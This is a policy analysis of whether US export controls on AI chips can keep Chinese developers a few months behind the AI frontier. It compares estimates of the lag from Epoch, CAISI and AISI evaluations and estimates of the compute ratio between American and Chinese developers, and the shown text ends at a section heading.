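# Whether denying computing power can keep a rival permanently one step behind the AI frontier

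## What is the difference between denying a rival leadership and denying it parity?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialised chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Exporters need a government licence to sell Chinese customers the most powerful of these chips or the machines that make them, and for most of that time the government has refused licences by default. The restrictions target computing power, or compute, because AI developers need enormous amounts of it and American companies design the best chips.

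Chinese developers have all the same stayed within months of the best American models. Critics take this as evidence that the controls have failed. Some defenders reply that the critics have the wrong aim in mind. To deny China parity would mean stopping it from reaching levels of capability that others have already reached. To deny it leadership would mean only stopping it from setting the frontier, the highest level that any developer has reached at a given date. A Chinese model that matches last year's best American one defeats an attempt to deny parity. It does nothing against an attempt to deny leadership, provided that the Americans have moved on in the meantime. (The companies at the front also hold models stronger than those they have released, so a rival can match every public model and still not be at the frontier.)

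Whether it makes sense to deny a rival leadership or parity depends on the danger a government fears. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton 2025) describes this as a choice between relative and absolute capabilities. If the fear is that a rival's AI could help someone make a biological weapon, the capability itself is the threat, and a rival that develops it six months late is still dangerous. If the advantage goes to whoever develops a capability first, a six-month lead may be enough. According to Paul Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, American officials have argued that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, considers that advantage theoretical. The disagreement has since narrowed to automated AI research,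 the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats the fundamental question as whether such automation would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually.

### What developers use compute for

Training turns a program with random settings into a working model. The computer runs the model on text, code or images, compares the output with the wanted result, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, each time. Larger models and more data generally give better results but require more calculations. Hampton cited an estimate, current in early 2025, that the compute used for the top models was doubling every six months. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given standard. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Epoch, which studies AI trends, estimated that this requirement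 halved every eight to nine months for language models between 2012 and 2023. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Developers also use compute to find better methods. They have to test each new design or training recipe on chips, usually at small scale and then at a larger one, and many ideas fail. Hampton reported that some experts therefore believe algorithmic progress itself depends on growing amounts of compute. Hampton's example is a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds.

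Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. One answer takes very little compared with training, but a company with millions of users needs compute for inference constantly. Research and customers draw on the same stock of chips, so a developer with few chips has to choose between them. The number of chips therefore matters as well as their quality. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) made this point against officials who defended one sale by saying that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, had already released a better chip. It noted that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still ran on the older one.

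### What the controls cover, and how they have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. They cover advanced chips, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them, and the equipment and American expertise that a Chinese factory would need to make such chips itself. Since November 2026, they have also covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some goods made outside the United States, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American technology can need American permission before it goes to China.

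BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave mainly military reasons for them. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons and speed up military decisions, and also in human rights abuses. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which differed mainly in that they exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to both modified chips by rewriting the thresholds around a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20,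 a cut-down H100 whose fast memory made it well suited to inference.

The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, relented in July, and in August approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip. The government would take 25%, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a security review. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats the legality of this arrangement as debatable. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips roughly in the H200's class. An exporter must certify that shipments of a product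 to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China started late and then stopped. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive said that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing was an obstacle as well as Washington. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong.

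Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, so the chips never had to enter China. The Biden administration tried to limit this in January 2025 with a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The gap stayed open until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The January rule set its ceiling at 21,000 units per chip, so the threshold equals roughly 570 chips of that strength, a small cluster by industry standards.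 Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule is meant to keep companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

### From a "sliding scale" to the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he recalled that the United States had long sought "relative" advantages in key technologies, using a "sliding scale" approach under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said that the strategic environment had changed and that the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips".

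The two policies have different effects over time. Suppose American companies make the tenth generation of some chip and China may buy the eighth. On a sliding scale, when the Americans reach the twelfth generation, China may buy the tenth, and the gap stays at two generations. Under a fixed ceiling, China stays at the eighth unless it can make something better itself, and the gap grows to four. The Biden administration chose a fixed ceiling and then, as AI Frontiers notes, progressively lowered it. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, concluded that Sullivan's phrase described the whole programme better than the administration's favourite slogan, "small yard, high fence". They argued that it should therefore be judged by whether the American lead had widened.

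Keeping a rival one step behind is much closer to the approach Sullivan gave up. The rival can advance as long as the gap remains. The second Trump administration has moved back towards this view on chips. It reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best" product. BIS attached conditions to H200 sales partly to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That aim is close to leadership denial, although it concerns computing rather than the models that companies build with it.

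The resemblance is limited because Sullivan was talking about chips. A government can roughly control the gap in chips by deciding which ones to license, but it can't control the gap between two countries' AI models, which depends on talent, data, copying and luck as well as compute. Someone can therefore want the largest possible lead in chips while expecting it to produce at most a small lead in models. On this reading, leadership denial keeps Sullivan's policy but gives it a more modest goal.

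Neither Sullivan nor the Commerce Department in October 2022 distinguished between matching the frontier and setting it. Leadership denial is an interpretation of the controls that has become more attractive as Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier. That does not make it wrong, but it is a reason to state it so that evidence could contradict it.

### The argument in three claims

Stated that way, the argument comes to this:

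1. A developer short of compute can keep following, reaching each new level some months after the leader.
2. The same shortage stops that developer from going first.
3. This can last indefinitely.

The argument makes two factual claims about AI development, that a developer with little compute can follow the frontier and that it cannot lead. If Chinese models fell steadily further behind, that would suggest following takes more compute than China has. If a developer with a fraction of its rivals' compute built the best model in the world, and its lead was more than a brief fluke, then scarcity would not prevent leading. Most of the risk that the argument is wrong lies in the second claim. Chinese companies are already visibly following, and the claim that they can do so with little compute mainly explains why a short lag doesn't show that the controls have failed.

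The claim that the arrangement can last is a forecast. It assumes that copying will not become fast enough, or Chinese-made chips plentiful enough, for the follower to catch up. It also assumes that American governments will maintain the chip shortage, and the H20 and H200 decisions show how quickly their policy can change.

Whether the United States should be satisfied with such a position is a policy question that the three claims do not settle. Someone could accept all three and still think the controls are bad policy. Triolo's main complaint is that the controls cost American firms sales and provoked China into restricting rare earths. He does not accept that they have slowed Chinese AI much, but his complaint would stand even if they had. Someone could also doubt that China will be able to keep following, and favour the controls more for that reason.

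### Lag, capability gap and compute ratio

People who argue about who is ahead often mean different quantities. The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in capability between their best models on the same day. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the leader's best model starts at 100 points on a test with no upper limit, then gains two points a month in the first year and four a month in the second. The follower reaches every score exactly six months after the leader. Both buy equally powerful chips, and the follower's stock grows faster from a low base.

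| | End of year one | End of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 124 | 172 |
| Follower's score | 112 | 148 |
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| Capability gap | 12 points | 24 points |
| Leader's chips | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Follower's chips | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Compute ratio | 10 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Over the second year, the lag has stayed the same, the capability gap has doubled and the compute ratio has fallen. An official tracking the lag in months would report a stable position, one comparing test scores would see the follower losing ground, and one counting chips would see it catching up. "One step behind" describes the lag, so a rival can stay one step behind while the capability gap grows every year.

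The compute ratio also depends on whether it compares countries, companies or single training runs. AI Frontiers put the ratio between the United States and China at roughly 10 to 1 in April 2026, counting each country's whole stock of AI chips. Suppose that in the first year of the example, five American companies share the million chips equally, while one Chinese company holds half of China's 100,000. Each American company then has 200,000 chips to the Chinese company's 50,000, a ratio of 4 to 1. If one American company uses a quarter of its chips to train its next big model and the Chinese company uses all of its chips, the two training runs are the same size, but the Chinese company has nothing left for experiments or customers until its run ends.

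## How far behind are Chinese models, and has the distance stayed the same?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few put the lag at weeks and one forecast puts it at almost a year. Much of this spread comes from differences in method. An evaluator has to choose the tests, combine the scores into one number, and find when an American model first reached that number, and each step can change the estimate by months. The figures here compare released models unless otherwise noted.

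### The longest record

The research group Epoch AI keeps the longest series of measurements, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more.

Epoch AI calculates the lag from model scores. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages the time gaps. In data through December 2025, the average lag was seven months, and every model that set a new high on the index was American.

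The lag has varied widely around that average, from four months to 14. It was longest after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The lag was also above average when the series ended in mid-December 2025. It was then about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet overtaken o3, which OpenAI released that April.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI published a similar figure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and found an average lag of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not, so the comparison is a fair stand-in for one between the two countries. The four months can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because Epoch had changed its rule for deciding when one model matches another. It now refitted the index many times on resampled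 data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those trials. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months. Epoch compared the new figure with its previous estimate for open models, an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. By that comparison, the lag had grown slightly.

### What government evaluators found

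The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it publishes its method and commits to benchmarks before seeing the results.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a technique from school and psychological testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is

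p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, gives each field equal weight, and rescales the abilities so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

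DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. They differ from CAISI's mainly in which tests they include. On three mathematics competitions V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, level with GPT-5.5 or nearly so. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles it scored 46% against 79%. A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not to questions it has never seen. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges, with an estimated 32% against 71%. DeepSeek had also left out some of the tests that require a model to work through a long task with tools, and V4 Pro was weakest on those.

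CAISI had seen the same pattern in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. That model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but did worse on software and hacking tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

The next leading Chinese model came closer to the frontier. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was therefore six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

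For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models only on hacking. It gave GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

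AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when released, so V4 Pro's lag there was longer than seven months. But AISI did not try to maximise the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result did not predict how soon open models would match GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models from April 2026 with unusually large gains in hacking ability.

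### Why percentages look so much smaller

Newspapers often report the capability gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The American lead in March was 2.7%. A similar measure from Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%.

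These percentages are hard to interpret, and Stanford's 2.7% in March is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's 9% in May. The size of the gap depends on the test. V4 Pro was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics competitions, where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, and 44% behind on PortBench. The gap also depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's CAISI score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would be 20%, although neither model's chance of solving any problem would have changed. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

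Bloomberg's series is still some evidence that Chinese models gained ground on the tests it uses, since a fall from over 10% to 3% is large and the method presumably stayed the same. Some Chinese experts draw a similar conclusion. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, that Chinese models were two or three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and were now two or three months behind. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, a weakness that also appears in CAISI's results.

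### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was by far the largest open-weight model yet. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. The evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. K3 beat the best public American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag.

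A week later, the British and American evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, published very different results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version and earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it on any.

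On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had succeeded in six and seven.

These gaps measure capability, so the lag in time has to be inferred from them. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench. K3 came out nearly three months after GPT-5.5 and still scored lower, so its lag on this test was at least that long. Chris McGuire, a supporter of strict chip controls, read the joint assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in cyber. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he said that China was staying around six to eight months behind overall. The evaluators were more cautious, calling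 the results preliminary and noting that they had estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which leaves a wide margin of error. They had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, rather than what the public could get them to do.

K3 can be popular with users yet poor at hacking, since people who vote on web pages are not testing whether a model can break into a browser. But its high scores may also exaggerate its general ability. One possible reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data copied from Claude would include plenty of ordinary coding but almost no exploits. A model trained on such data could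 match Claude on the usual benchmarks and still lack its hacking skills.

The explanation fits K3 but fits GLM-5.2 less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, so Chinese models don't all share a weakness in hacking. Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking. None of the 35 benchmarks it published for K3 tested cyber skills.

K3 also shows signs of uneven ability outside cyber. In Epoch's first results, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Anthropic has no reason to filter mathematics. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark called K3's scores exceptionally strong but detected a brittleness that suggested tuning to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but his suspicion is consistent with what CAISI found when it gave earlier Chinese models private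 tests.

### How the method changes the answer

K3's estimated lag also depends heavily on how it is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated it in several ways within days of the model's announcement. One set of estimates used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Everyday agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of that index's weight. The other set used a preliminary score on Epoch's index.

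| Index | Method | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models above and below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines for each country | 2.9 |
| Epoch (preliminary) | Nearest American models above and below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch (preliminary) | Trend lines for each country | 6.1 |
| Epoch (preliminary) | Forecast time for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview | 11 |

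The answer depends most on which index is used. If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never do on Epoch's.

Few models have exactly the same score, so comparing K3 with the models closest to it gives a range for how far behind it is. On Epoch's index, K3 had passed GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, but not GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. The range is narrow when American companies release a new model every month. It was much wider in 2023, when GPT-4 scored far above the next model down.

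Fitting a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measuring the distance between the lines gives an estimate that depends less on who released a model most recently. But trend lines smooth over sudden changes, so if K3 was a real break with the past, they would be slow to reflect it.

Between releases, the follower's lag grows by one day every day, then drops suddenly when a new model appears. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on the day it came out. If no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have been about seven months a month later. Government evaluators usually measure the lag at a model's release date, when it is shortest, whereas Epoch averages it over every day. A six-month lag at release is therefore compatible with a longer average.

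Even a single index changes over time, because Epoch recalculates all its scores as new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2 had 144.6 points and o3 had 146.8 in the December 2025 data, but they had 146.5 and 147.3 in the May 2026 data. The gap fell from about two points to less than one, which counts as a tie under Epoch's original rule. That small revision could shorten China's estimated lag at the beginning of December 2025 by more than three months, although neither model had changed.

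The 11 months in the last row of the table is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most estimates instead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A policymaker may care more about the forecast. After the leader makes a large jump, the backward-looking lag stays small for a while, because the follower still resembles a fairly recent model. The lag grows only later, if the follower takes a long time to match the jump. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, with a 90% range from December 2026 to June 2027.

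### Models that the public cannot use

Anthropic's employees began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of nearly the same ability, to the public. If a Chinese model reaches that level in early March 2027, the lag will be nine months counting from Fable 5's release, 11 from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and more than 12 from its first use inside Anthropic.

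CAISI was able to test the restricted model, Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench. The best public model in that comparison scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, so comparing only public models would have shown a little over half of the gap. The effect varied between tests, and on CAISI's hacking challenges the public GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview.

Chinese companies may hold models back as well. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec made this point in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, arguing that the real gap may be smaller than it looks. What matters is the difference between the two delays:

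true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

The public lag is correct only if American and Chinese companies wait equally long before releasing their models. If an American company waits three months and a Chinese one waits one, the public lag is two months too short. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well, but in 2026 the American ones were probably longer. Scaling01 argues that American developers test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month, and that they were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to release quickly, since a model just behind the best today will look dated within months.

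### Whether the lag has changed

The lag was clearly longer in early 2024, when China had still not matched GPT-4 after more than a year. Since late 2025, estimates from broad sets of tests have mostly stayed between four and eight months. On Epoch's index, China was about eight months behind in December 2025, and K3 was four to six months behind in July 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Both comparisons suggest a shorter lag by the summer, but using a different matching rule or recalculating the index can change the estimates by at least as much.

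In cyber, the lag may have stopped shrinking. AISI estimated it at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in June 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this is weak evidence that the lag is growing again, but it does count against the idea that the lag was steadily disappearing.

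The evidence is strong that Chinese models were still behind on broad tests, by months rather than years. The evidence on whether the lag was changing is much weaker, because a lag that shrank or grew by two months a year would look the same in these data as a constant one. A constant lag is the simplest reading of the record since late 2025, but that record covers barely a year.

Claude Fable 5 scored about 160 on Epoch's index in the summer, when K3 had about 155.5. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record and more than the earlier trend predicted. A Chinese model would now need about 169 points to keep the gap as small as it was in July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of the chip controls,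 the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag is still between four and eight months, a Chinese model should reach 174 between about March and July 2027.

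## How large is the compute shortage, and how much of it do the controls cause?

Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimate in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) that the top five American AI developers have on average about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones. Their 80% interval runs from six to 18. Khan worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, which introduced the controls, but other recent estimates are fairly close. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the ratio between the two countries at roughly seven in November, and Rhodium Group put it at about six.

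Pilz and Khan also compared whole countries. Their ratio is about eight if each chip counts towards the home country of the company that uses it, and about 11 if it counts towards the country where it is installed.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

These two national figures differ mainly because Chinese companies rent so many chips abroad. In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that China could use, for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Zakaria converted the chips into H100-equivalents, which compare how many 8-bit calculations a chip and Nvidia's H100 can each do per second.

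| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

More than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use is outside China. If American companies use eight times as much compute as Chinese companies, excluding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the ratio to about 12.5. Pilz and Khan's ratio, which counts chips by location, is slightly lower, probably because American companies also keep some of their chips abroad.

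Counts of ownership exclude rented chips. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projected that in 2026 China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States, a ratio of more than 20. The gap in production is wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip) and Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, only 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111. The production ratio indicates how China would fare if it had to rely on Huawei, but Chinese developers can currently use far more compute than Huawei supplies. The ratio by user is a better comparison for the present lag.

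All these ratios depend on uncertain totals. In the second part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He had not seen Zakaria's number and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, since Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

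### Counting memory instead of arithmetic

Calculations per second are a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training, but a poor one for inference. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating, so memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reaches the chip) often matters more. The H100 and H200 perform the same number of calculations per second. According to the Institute for Progress, they contain the same computing die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), but the H200 is better at inference because it has more and better memory.

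Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic changes the ratio because China bought so many H20s, which Nvidia designed with weak arithmetic and fast memory. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them. They match 224,000 H100s in arithmetic but about 1.8 million in bandwidth, since an H20 reads four terabytes a second from memory and an H100 reads 3.35. Counting just the H20s by bandwidth would raise China's total from 2.8 million H100 equivalents to 4.4 million. If everyone else's chips were counted as before, Pilz and Khan's national ratio of eight would fall to about five.

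China's shortage is therefore worse for training than for serving customers. Nobody outside China knows how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice. ChinaTalk assumed the chips meet their published specifications. If they don't, China has less usable compute than any of these counts suggest.

### Which Chinese developer is the follower?

Compute varies widely among the five companies in the average. Seed, a research division of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has access to far more compute than DeepSeek does. A cluster that ByteDance shares with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that preceded its breakthrough in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s. It had other chips and has added more since, but the big companies have far more compute. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a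 Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the chips in that one contract have about 18 times the compute of the V3 cluster.

The average gap in chips between American and Chinese developers may not match the gap that any one Chinese company faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five American developers have a million chips each, while one Chinese developer has 300,000 and four others have 50,000 each. The Chinese developers average 100,000 chips, a tenth of the American average, but each American developer has 3.3 times as many as the largest Chinese developer and 20 times as many as each of the others.

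DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, not ByteDance, made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in the British and American government tests. The developers whose lag was measured may therefore have had a compute disadvantage larger than ten to one. China as a whole has more compute than any one of them can use, and Beijing could in principle direct more of it to one laboratory. Even then, that laboratory might only match a single American company. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a 2026 tour of Chinese AI companies, cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

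### What would China have bought without the controls?

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, has argued that without the controls Chinese companies might have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. The cost makes this plausible for China as a whole, but difficult for any one company. Two of the smuggling cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so a million would have cost about $25 billion, not counting buildings and power supply. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years.

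Chinese companies have shown that they can collectively spend on this scale. They bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the American government stopped the sales in April 2025. If Nvidia could have supplied them, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, with more than three times the H20s' total arithmetic capacity. But the H20s had as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. On these purchases, the controls therefore greatly reduced the training capacity China got for its money, but did not reduce its inference capacity.

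Several Chinese executives have said that chips are their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed bans on shipments of advanced chips, as quoted by TIME. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than it had planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies hold back many of their models and have far more compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

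Executives have reasons to blame disappointing results on a chip shortage, so their statements deserve some scepticism. Tencent's is the most convincing, because the company had set the money aside and then did not spend it. Liang's is harder to generalise, because a successful hedge fund he had founded paid for DeepSeek, and most start-ups have no such backer.

### Money and the early American lead

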